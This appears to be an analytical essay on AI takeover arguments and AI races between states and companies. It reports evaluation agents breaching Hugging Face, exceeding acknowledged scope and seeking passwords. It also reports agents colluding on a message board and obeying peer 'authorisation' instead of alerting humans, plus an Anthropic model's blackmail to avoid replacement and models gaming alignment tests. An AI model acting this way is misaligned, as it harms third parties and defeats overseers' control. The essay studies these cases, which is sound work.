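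OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Wijk and colleagues looked at the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 66 showed a broader interest in getting hold of shared infrastructure or passwords. The second number matters more for Carlsmith's argument because it reflects the step the argument needs, from an ordinary goal to seeking power. OpenAI had not trained these agents to want passwords for their own sake. The agents collected them because access might be useful later.

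The agents also understood their instructions. Many wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds, and a few refused to take part. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another stopped because it had no permission to harm real infrastructure, but resumed when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases in which an agent considered whether to alert a human, but none of these agents did so.

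Carlsmith's later essay helps show how limited the agents' aims were. He had come to think his earlier work was too vague about when seeking power would be worth it, and he compares an AI to an employee who could steal $10 million from her company. Her decision depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying, and how badly she wants to avoid being caught. An agent stuck on an impossible task had a poor alternative to cheating, little to lose if cheating failed, and weak objections to hacking strangers. But it was trying to get a pass mark in a test that would end within days, and someone who fears an AI takeover needs a reason to expect much larger ambitions.

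The agents did not always pursue their own scores. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help what they called the "collective". One agent with a large budget left hesitated to end its run for such an experiment, and other agents persuaded it to go ahead. OpenAI lists this adoption of other agents' goals as one of four kinds of misalignment behind the incident. The others are cheating for reward, persistence on impossible tasks and unauthorised communication. OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication and complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved.

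Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI not to investigate how training had produced this behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

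### Carelessness and the off switch

Gyges (2026) argued in *AI Isn’t That Dangerous* that there is no rogue AI, only AI that someone forgot to turn off or was not paying attention to. The agents had been told to hack, and "they just hacked into the wrong things". Gyges thinks AI companies are the real danger and wants people to supervise AI as they supervise airlines, banks and power plants.

OpenAI's own account strongly supports this objection. A team inside the company noticed the agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. It later calculated that the software's current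 version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. When OpenAI repeated the evaluation, it found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

Better supervision would very probably have prevented this break-in, but poor supervision does not explain why the agents attempted it. If an employee empties a till that was left open overnight, the shop has a problem with the employee as well as with its security. OpenAI had asked for hacking, as Gyges says, but the instructions limited each agent to one flaw in one program, and the agents repeatedly acknowledged that limit before breaking it.

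If the only problem was that people weren't paying attention, it should stay fixed as long as they keep watching. If the agents' aims were also at fault, safety will depend on people keeping up with systems that become faster and more capable. The investigators were already struggling to keep up when they handed most of the reading to one of the models involved.

Gyges also makes the popular point that people can unplug an AI, because it needs electricity, hardware and constant maintenance that humans provide. This was true in July, when the agents depended on OpenAI's computers. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it began stopping the runs and quarantined the main model. Hugging Face had already locked the agents out of its systems on 13 July.

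But people have to know that there is something to switch off. OpenAI's monitoring set off the decisive investigation only on 19 July, about eleven days after the message board reappeared. This delay is a mild version of the problem Wiener described with his driver, who sees the wall too late to stop. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity.

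People also have to be willing to use the switch. The chimpanzees in Carlsmith's example are easy to lock up, but people want their vaccines. He thinks a laboratory could easily shut down a system it caught opening a Bitcoin wallet, but would find it much harder to shut down one that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. The off switch is a strong argument against fearing present systems, but it weakens as systems spread across more machines and more people depend on them.

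### Is "rogue" the right word?

Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a student at Oxford, raised a more philosophical objection in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer 2026). They argued that the idea of rogue AI contradicts itself, because it requires a system intelligent enough to overpower humanity yet unable to see that it is carrying out an order in an absurd way. A truly general intelligence would step back and question the order. In their view, language models cannot do this because they are "plot extenders", which continue a story from the inside and cannot notice that it has stopped making sense. On this view, the break-in shows the limits of AI's generality.

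Much of what happened fits this description. A person who spent days attacking a company to fool a scorer would probably have wondered at some point whether the scorer existed. The agents also tended to go along with whatever others were doing on the message board, which looks like continuing a plot.

The transcripts give less support to the claim that the models cannot question what they are doing. Some agents stopped, called the attack unethical and left. One asked whether it could email a researcher from a hacked account, and another vetoed the idea as manipulation. Archer and Suhendra could reply that an agent that writes down a moral objection is only extending a different plot. That reply would be consistent, but it would make it hard to say what evidence could count against their claim.

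Carlsmith's argument requires systems that plan well and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, but not the kind of general intelligence that Archer and Suhendra describe. A system could meet those requirements while being unable to reflect on whether its goal was sensible. If Archer and Suhendra are right about language models, people have less reason to worry about AI rebelling against its makers and more reason to worry about capable systems that keep pursuing a goal even when it isn't sensible. Archer and Suhendra themselves write in their subtitle that AIs "still pose risks".

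They make the same argument about an Anthropic model that blackmailed an employee to avoid being replaced. That case is weaker evidence of danger than the break-in at Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI designed. The blackmailed employee was fictional, and Anthropic's researchers had designed the situation to see what the model would do.

### What later models add

Gyges expects smarter models to be better at working out what people really want. OpenAI's next major model gives this some support. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI called the model its most aligned so far, and found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security restrictions and stay within its authorised task. But it was harder to monitor through its written reasoning.

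The break-in may partly explain Astra's good results. In August OpenAI said that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release, and had moved staff to security, safety and alignment. It was also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. It was already applying many of these changes to its next generation of models. Astra's better behaviour therefore does not show that alignment improves automatically with capability. OpenAI said the work had come at significant cost and had delayed its frontier research, so at least one company has accepted a setback for the sake of alignment while racing its competitors.

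Carlsmith thinks AI systems would seek power on a large scale only if they had aims that extend well beyond their current task. The break-in does not show whether models have such aims, because the Hugging Face agents were trying to pass a test. Carlsmith expects developers to want some systems that plan further ahead, for example to help a company grow over five years, but he thinks many useful tasks are too short to give a system much reason to gather power.

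A system with longer-term aims might also give the answers its trainers want during training so that they will leave its goals alone and put it to use. From the outside, it would look just like a model that shared their goals.

Researchers may find it increasingly difficult to tell whether a model does well on an alignment test because it has good aims or because it has correctly guessed that it is being tested. OpenAI has described models that reasoned so elaborately about how their trainers would score them that its staff struggled to say whether a model thought it was in an alignment test. Carlsmith predicted in 2021 that warning shots would become rarer as systems grew more capable, whether or not developers had fixed the underlying problem, because a more capable system can better predict what people will catch. A year without warning shots after 2026 would therefore be only modest evidence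 that the danger had passed.

### How much power AI would need

If an AI system sought power and gained it, humans would not necessarily lose all of theirs. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales examines the neglected step from AI takeover to human disempowerment, which falls within Carlsmith's fifth premise. He asks what would follow if AI systems actively took power for themselves, and leaves aside human takeover and gradual disempowerment.

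He separates three things people might mean by disempowerment. *Domination* means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. The power has to be illegitimate, since a good basketball coach has power over the players without disempowering them. *Incapacitation* means that people lose the ability to build decent lives, for example because they cannot get food or shelter. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

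AI systems could gain power over people without using it against them or taking away all their say over the future. If AI systems owned most of the world's companies but left governments, farms and families alone, people might still live well and vote on their laws, although they would have reason to fear what the owners could do to them. Bales thinks that if AI systems controlled crucial military and economic systems, they would plausibly dominate people in the sense of being able to control them, even if they never did so. It takes more argument to show that they would use this power, or that humans would lose all say over the future.

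Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI empowerment, and that the case for expecting it is speculative. He guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act to reduce the risk. This makes premise 5 harder to establish than it looks, since "permanently disempowering" nearly everyone is about as radical as disempowerment gets. Carlsmith's 40% for this premise already allows for a lot of doubt, but a reader persuaded by Bales might go lower. Changing it to 10% and leaving his other estimates alone would reduce the original total from about 5% to 1.3%.

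The agents of July 2026 were nowhere near that level of power. When Hugging Face cut off their access, one concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

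## Danger from rivalry between states and between companies

Governments could fight a war over AI even if all six of Carlsmith's premises were false and the AI systems did exactly what their owners wanted. They would only have to believe that the country with the best AI will be able to dominate the others.

Great powers are prone to this kind of fear because no higher authority can enforce promises between them. *AI Governance*, an overview of the field that Dafoe wrote in 2022, describes the resulting *security dilemma*. A state arms to protect itself, its neighbours feel less safe and arm too, and everyone can end up worse off even if nobody wants conquest. Nuclear competition eventually slowed because once a country could be sure of destroying an attacker's cities, a 300th warhead added little. Dafoe thinks competition over AI may not level off this way, since the next improvement may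 always be worth having.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes what states hope to gain from AI. If AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a country with more AI chips has in effect a larger workforce. It might also gain "subnuclear dominance", for example through a cyberweapon that could wreck a rival's infrastructure but leave its nuclear missiles intact. The largest gain would be a "strategic monopoly", which would neutralise the missiles too and leave the rival at the country's mercy.

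### How a race could lead to war

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a country racing to build superintelligence might lose control of it, lose the race, or provoke a war. The country that starts the race might not win it. For example, the United States could frighten China into a race that China would otherwise have avoided, and then lose to it.

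Rendall and colleagues describe several ways a race could lead to war. One is that crises would move faster. Armed forces that automate more of their work leave their leaders less time to think, and a weaker state that feels it is losing ground might even automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have assured others that they won't do this, but the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent.

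In a rivalry over AI, neither country would know how strong the other was. Countries can count each other's missiles and aircraft by satellite, but they can't count AI capability that way, and researchers' tests of it are imprecise. Both countries could expect to win, even though one might already have lost control of its communications to a hidden cyberattack.

A state might also attack because it expected a rival to gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so these cases are evidence that fear leads people to consider preventive war, but weaker evidence that it leads them to start one.

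Rendall and colleagues have their own doubts about preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a cyberattack might not stop a rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed country for doing something that looks harmless. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, since the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and was already a possible cause of war.

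Dafoe uses game theory to estimate how much risk a rational leader might accept. Two countries compete for a prize by running greater and greater risks until one backs down. In a standard version of the game, each side gives up, on average, a third of what the prize is worth. A leader who thinks winning would be as good as nuclear war would be bad, compared with the present, might then accept up to a 33% chance of nuclear war. Nobody knows how much real leaders would value winning, and the estimate assumes that both sides understand the game and can see what risks the other is taking. Dafoe expects people to do worse in practice. He compares the contest to an auction in which losing bidders must also pay, which economists joke is a quick way to raise $100 from a $10 prize.

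### A race that defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the assumptions behind the case for racing to argue against it. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They conclude that the United States must build it first.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if China believed the same things, it would see an American project that would soon make its nuclear deterrent useless as a threat to its survival. It would then have good reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project finished. A limited attack with conventional weapons or hacking might look less dangerous than permanent defeat. China could also steal the research, which would end the American lead. Security good enough to prevent the theft would give China more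 reason to attack.

They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- China might not understand what superintelligence means. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to hurry.
- The United States might hide its progress. But such a project would need enormous data centres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers.
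- China might hold off because it expected to win. But the race would then have to be so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

Even an American victory could put democracy at risk, because a few people would control a system stronger than any army.

The first of these replies is weaker than it looks. An American government might race *because* it expects China to understand the stakes in a few years and hopes to finish before then. In the meantime, it would have little reason to fear an attack. Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest when both governments recognize the stakes at about the same time.

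They conclude that the two countries face a *trust dilemma*. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back too. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with the following scores, shown from one country's point of view:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
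| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back scores 10*p* on average and racing scores 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is more than one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that even inspections that are far from perfect could keep both countries out of a race.

The result depends heavily on the score of 2 for racing alone. If that score were 8, the country should hold back only if it thought its rival had more than a one in three chance of doing the same. If it were above 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and the country would do better to race even if it were certain its rival would hold back. Katzke and Futerman score racing alone low because they think that even a country with no competitor would risk war, loss of control and tyranny. A president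 who expected to win quickly and stay in charge would score it much higher, and would not see the race as a trap.

They also show how a government could knowingly risk human extinction. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they think a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad for them as an uncontrolled one, they will build their own. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one from 20% to 5% would reverse the decision.

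### Whether AI could cancel nuclear deterrence

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that superintelligence would enable anyone to defeat a nuclear-armed state. He argues this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

An attacker could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying nearly all of the enemy's weapons or stopping nearly all of them in flight. Destroying them would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores, and hitting them at the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, and Fearon does not see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could also add decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Missile defence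 would be harder still, because a country that feared a perfect shield could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

Fearon's favourite example is North Korea. Its economy is tiny beside America's, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. America would face the same problem even if AI made it many times richer. He therefore thinks reaching advanced AI first is not valuable enough to justify a panicked arms race or a preventive attack.

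The argument depends on how much a superintelligence could do. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the people in charge of the missiles, but he thinks that if anything is possible, nobody can plan for it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They compare people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. But the comparison also makes it hard to be confident that superintelligence would succeed. Intelligence alone cannot solve some of the obstacles Fearon raises, such as missing information and untested hardware. His case is strongest for systems not much beyond today's.

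Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt for a different reason that one country would get so far ahead. They say the American and Chinese programmes are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that a lead of a few months could be enough if AI took over AI research and improved itself much faster than people could.

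Even if Fearon is right about the weapons, leaders may not believe him. Karl Mueller argues in the same volume that a state might attack because it fears that a rival will soon be able to disarm it, whether or not this is technically possible. Fearon also worries about mutual fear in a crisis, and about the risks that states would take as they rushed to protect their arsenals. His argument therefore weakens the reasons for racing more than it rules out war. It is also less reassuring for places without their own nuclear weapons, since he accepts that better targeting could help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan.

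### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues think states could use the fear of attack to restrain one another. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Each superpower would make clear that it will disable any rival project that seems likely to produce a strategic monopoly or get out of control. No state would then attempt such a project, because it would not expect to finish it.

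A state would escalate in steps, beginning by spying on its rival's laboratories. It might then secretly sabotage the training of a model, for instance by bribing an insider or corrupting the data. If that failed, it could openly hack the cooling or power supply of a data centre, and after that bomb the building. Finally, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe superpowers are already in roughly this position, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. A buried one could take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars. But they don't expect the arrangement to stay stable without work. They want states to explain in advance what would provoke each step, to build data centres far from cities, and to accept inspections so that no state bombs an ordinary chatbot service by mistake.

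Nuclear deterrence relies on punishing an attack after it happens, and a nuclear explosion is easy to detect. MAIM requires stopping a project before it succeeds, so each state has to know how far the other has got. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, argues that they often won't know. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake this for a rush to superintelligence. It might also miss a real advance, because better algorithms are harder to photograph than new buildings. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised by how much it had achieved with comparatively little money and hardware.

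Uncertainty could also push both sides to strike early. If each expects the other to attack on suspicion of a breakthrough, each has a reason to attack before it comes under suspicion. Arnold worries that a breakthrough could come too quickly for spies to report it. *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly argues that if AI could improve itself to superintelligence in days or weeks, a rival that waited for the process to begin might act too late.

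The threats may not be believable either. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an analyst at RAND, an American research organisation, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Hacking is less drastic, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warned in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if developers learned to protect their projects against hackers and saboteurs, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone. States have not agreed on how serious an attack on a data centre would be. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) asks whether AI companies and scientists would become lawful targets in wartime if an army depended on their systems.

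Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these problems come from building superintelligence and would arise under any policy. Rivals will spy on one another, misread what they see and consider sabotage anyway, so agreed warnings and inspections can only help. They note that most projections have self-improvement taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also think a threat can work without an exact threshold. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold.

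This is a good defence of the inspections and warnings, which would be useful even without threats of sabotage. It is less convincing as a defence of the threats. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that governments will come to accept sabotage as self-defence, but that would also make it easier for a government to justify a mistaken attack.

### Whether the United States and China are racing

American officials often talk as if a race were under way. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. After DeepSeek's release, Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*).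 In September 2026 Donald Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear that China is running the same race. They rely partly on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric of AI competition and concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe the story, and others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat.

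Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding is about who tells the story of a race, so Chinese leaders could still be pursuing superintelligence without advertising it. Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not obviously seem to be racing *in public*. They also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

Other evidence suggests that China is competing hard, but perhaps for something other than AGI. Arnold notes that the big American laboratories openly say their goal is AGI or superintelligence, while China's top laboratories talk about helping the country lead the world in AI by 2030. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Chinese developers are racing along other lines, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of what Beijing wants from AI. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*,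 by contrast, describes AI leadership as a strategic imperative for both governments, and describes the leading companies in both countries as racing to AGI.

These accounts can mostly be reconciled. Both countries want to lead in AI, and companies in both may want to build AGI, but there is little public evidence that the Chinese state is rushing to superintelligence. The United States is not acting as if it were in an all-out race either. Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The two governments have also been talking. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, and Liu and Widder wrote in November that the leaders expected to continue their discussion of AI at a summit in Shenzhen.

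China's beliefs also matter for deterrence. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists the premises behind deterrence plans. The first is that China expects a lone American superintelligence to remove the Communist Party from power or end China's standing as a great power. If China does not expect this, it has little reason to join a race or sabotage one. American warnings could give it a reason to do either. Rendall and colleagues point out that a China that is not racing now may feel compelled to start if it hears often enough that the race has begun.

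### What companies compete for

A company that falls behind in AI could lose customers, researchers and investment, and it may fear that it will never catch up. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has speculated about doing a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month. Hendrycks and Khoja cite both men as evidence that most leading companies plan to automate AI research.

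Investors add to the pressure because developers pay for training long before customers pay for the result. In an invented example, a company spends $20 billion a year and earns $8 billion. It has to raise the other $12 billion from investors who expect it to be among the winners, and they will be harder to persuade if a rival has just released a better model. Its managers could therefore want to slow down but believe the company can't afford to. Some companies can, and OpenAI accepted a delay to its research after the break-in at Hugging Face.

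Governments have the same effect when they treat companies as national champions. The Trump administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race. Companies also appeal to national rivalry. Dafoe recounts that Mark Zuckerberg's notes for an appearance before Congress included the argument that breaking up Facebook would "strengthen Chinese companies". In August 2026 Zuckerberg was still stressing the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing down geopolitical rivals. According to Rendall and colleagues, much of the lobbying based on the Chinese threat comes from the technology industry. Its executives may sincerely believe in the threat, but they also have a financial interest in the government believing in it. If they exaggerate it, commercial competition can help to start a military contest between states.

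Companies and states want different things in at least three areas. A chip maker gains from selling to China, while a government that fears China's army may want to stop the sale. A government may also want laboratories to guard their models as closely as military secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax, and admit that fixing it would take time and effort that companies need to stay competitive. Finally, a company wants to have the best model, but a country may gain more from using good models well. Fearon suspects that the greatest military benefits will go to whoever uses AI to make its defence industry far more efficient, which depends on factories and politics as much as on laboratories. An American company could therefore build the best model without giving the United States much of an advantage.

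Competition between companies can also do harm without any war or malfunction. Dafoe calls one such harm *value erosion*. For example, two firms might sell AI assistants to offices. One lets its assistant read every employee's private messages, which makes it more useful to managers, and the other does the same to keep its customers. Both assistants work as intended, but employees lose their privacy even if neither firm wanted that. Dafoe thinks competition could erode equality and other values in the same way, wherever giving them up brings an advantage.

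A government could stop its companies from racing by merging them into one national project, like the one the commission proposed to Congress. But this would make the rivalry between states more dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues picture such a project as a compound in the American desert, full of AI chips and top researchers, with the declared aim of a strategic monopoly. China could watch the compound by satellite and would have to decide whether to let the project finish.

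## How racing makes misaligned systems more likely

A developer can release a system sooner by testing it less, monitoring it less, or leaving a known fault unfixed. Each shortcut makes it more likely that a misaligned system gets into use. Since at least 2013, researchers have used mathematical models to work out how far competition pushes developers into taking such shortcuts. In 2026, researchers reported how people and language models behave in games that simulate the race. OpenAI twice paused training of its latest models that same year.

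### A leader with a rival close behind

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that ruins the prize for everyone.

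A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by *D*. If the leader chooses a safety of *s*, the rival can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, and its victory would then be worth about *s* − *D* to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*) on average. The rival therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

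*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. If the leader tried a safety of 0.5, the rival could win with a safety of almost 0.3. Winning would then be worth almost 0.3 to the rival, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.1. The leader could accept defeat, but a rival's victory with a 30% chance of avoiding disaster is worth only 0.06 to it, and its own victory with a 25% chance is worth 0.25. So the leader cuts its safety to 0.25, even though neither team is careless or mistaken about the danger.

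Halving the enmity to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety to 0.5 and lowers the chance of disaster to 50%. Between companies, enmity may mostly reflect how much more the winner would earn than the losers, rather than hatred. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge by every company to give part of its winnings to good causes. If companies valued the donations as highly as their own profits, a pledge of half the winnings would reduce an enmity of 0.8 to 0.4. The pledge would help less if they valued the donations less. The winner might also become powerful enough to break its pledge.

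### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that do not know even that. A company can be in the last position even when it knows how much money and talent it has, because it may not know how hard the problem is.

In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, differences in capability mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by skipping precautions. The table shows the chance of disaster from the model's formulas when µ is 2 and enmity is 1.

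| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. A team's own recklessness hurts it only if it wins, and a team with four rivals will probably lose anyway, so it risks less by being reckless.

Information makes the race more dangerous because it shows teams when the race is close. Two teams that know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities gain too little from cutting safety to justify it. If they learn that they are almost level (*D* is close to 0), the leader has to give up nearly all its safety to stay ahead.

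Both effects have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and µ is high, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams cut safety in this case and, with more teams, the winner is less likely to be weak. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. When µ and enmity are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

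Nobody can measure µ or enmity for real companies, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model is useful for showing which changes would raise or lower the risk. Some of these effects also appear in later models, while others are reversed.

### When a country would gain by pausing

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is no worse than losing to the most hated rival, since both are worth 0. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a disaster to be worse than losing. Two states choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. Pausing carries no risk of losing control. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of the superintelligence, which would be ruinous for both states.

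What the states do depends on four quantities:

- how far one state is ahead of the other
- how much better it is to win than to lose
- how uncertain it is that the more capable state will win
- how bad losing control would be, compared with the benefit of a safe victory.

Suppose the two states are evenly matched and the winner takes everything. A safe victory is worth 1, defeat is worth 0, and losing control is worth −*C*. If both states pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely. A state that races against a paused rival raises its chance of winning to 82%, given the low level of uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues use in their main example. Under their formulas, both states race if *C* is below about 1.6. If *C* is above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races. Between those values, each prefers to do whatever the other does, which is the trust dilemma that Katzke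 and Futerman described.

If winning brings only 70% of this advantage over losing, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. With the original prize but twice the uncertainty, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. States therefore have more reason to hold back if the loser would still do fairly well, or if racing might not bring victory.

If one state has a clear lead, it may instead pause while the other races. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and *C* is 2. The leader is likely to win anyway and does not want to risk a catastrophe. The weaker state can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing, and thinks this is worth the risk.

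Anyone who thinks losing control would mean extinction would probably put *C* far above 8.9, and would pause. But governments act on their own view of the danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see losing control as a serious danger, and cite opinion polls, expert statements, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the government safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and public worry does not always change what leaders do. In September 2026 Donald Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers. But Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that Trump also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it was ahead of China.

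In this model, when both states "pause", each still has an even chance of building superintelligence, and the result is certain to be safe. This is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban. A treaty that stopped everyone from building superintelligence would give neither state the prize, so the thresholds above would not apply to it. Two members of the team, Anthony Aguirre and Risto Uuk, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

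### Two companies that can change speed

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", meaning that companies should slow down enough for safety research to catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked whether two companies that care only about profit could slow down without a government making them.

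In the model, each of the two companies can change how fast it develops AI at any moment, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than full speed. There is no danger while the best AI is no more advanced than safety research can handle. Once it is more advanced, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. A company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, but if both advance equally, both earn more.

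The results are easiest to follow if the yearly risk of disaster is the same whenever AI is ahead of safety research. Suppose that slowing to the pace of safety research would cost each company 10 percentage points of yearly profit growth if both did it, and would cost a company 25 points if it slowed alone. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the model's two thresholds:

- If the risk is below 10% a year, the companies cannot sustain an agreement to pace, because either would gain by racing.
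- If the risk is between 10% and 25%, the companies could settle into either racing or pacing. Neither would gain by changing course alone, even though both would be better off pacing.
- If the risk is above 25%, pacing can last but permanent racing cannot, because a company would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival did not.

In the middle range, fear of a renewed race can keep both companies to an agreement. Each company paces itself as long as the other does, and if either breaks the agreement, both race from then on.

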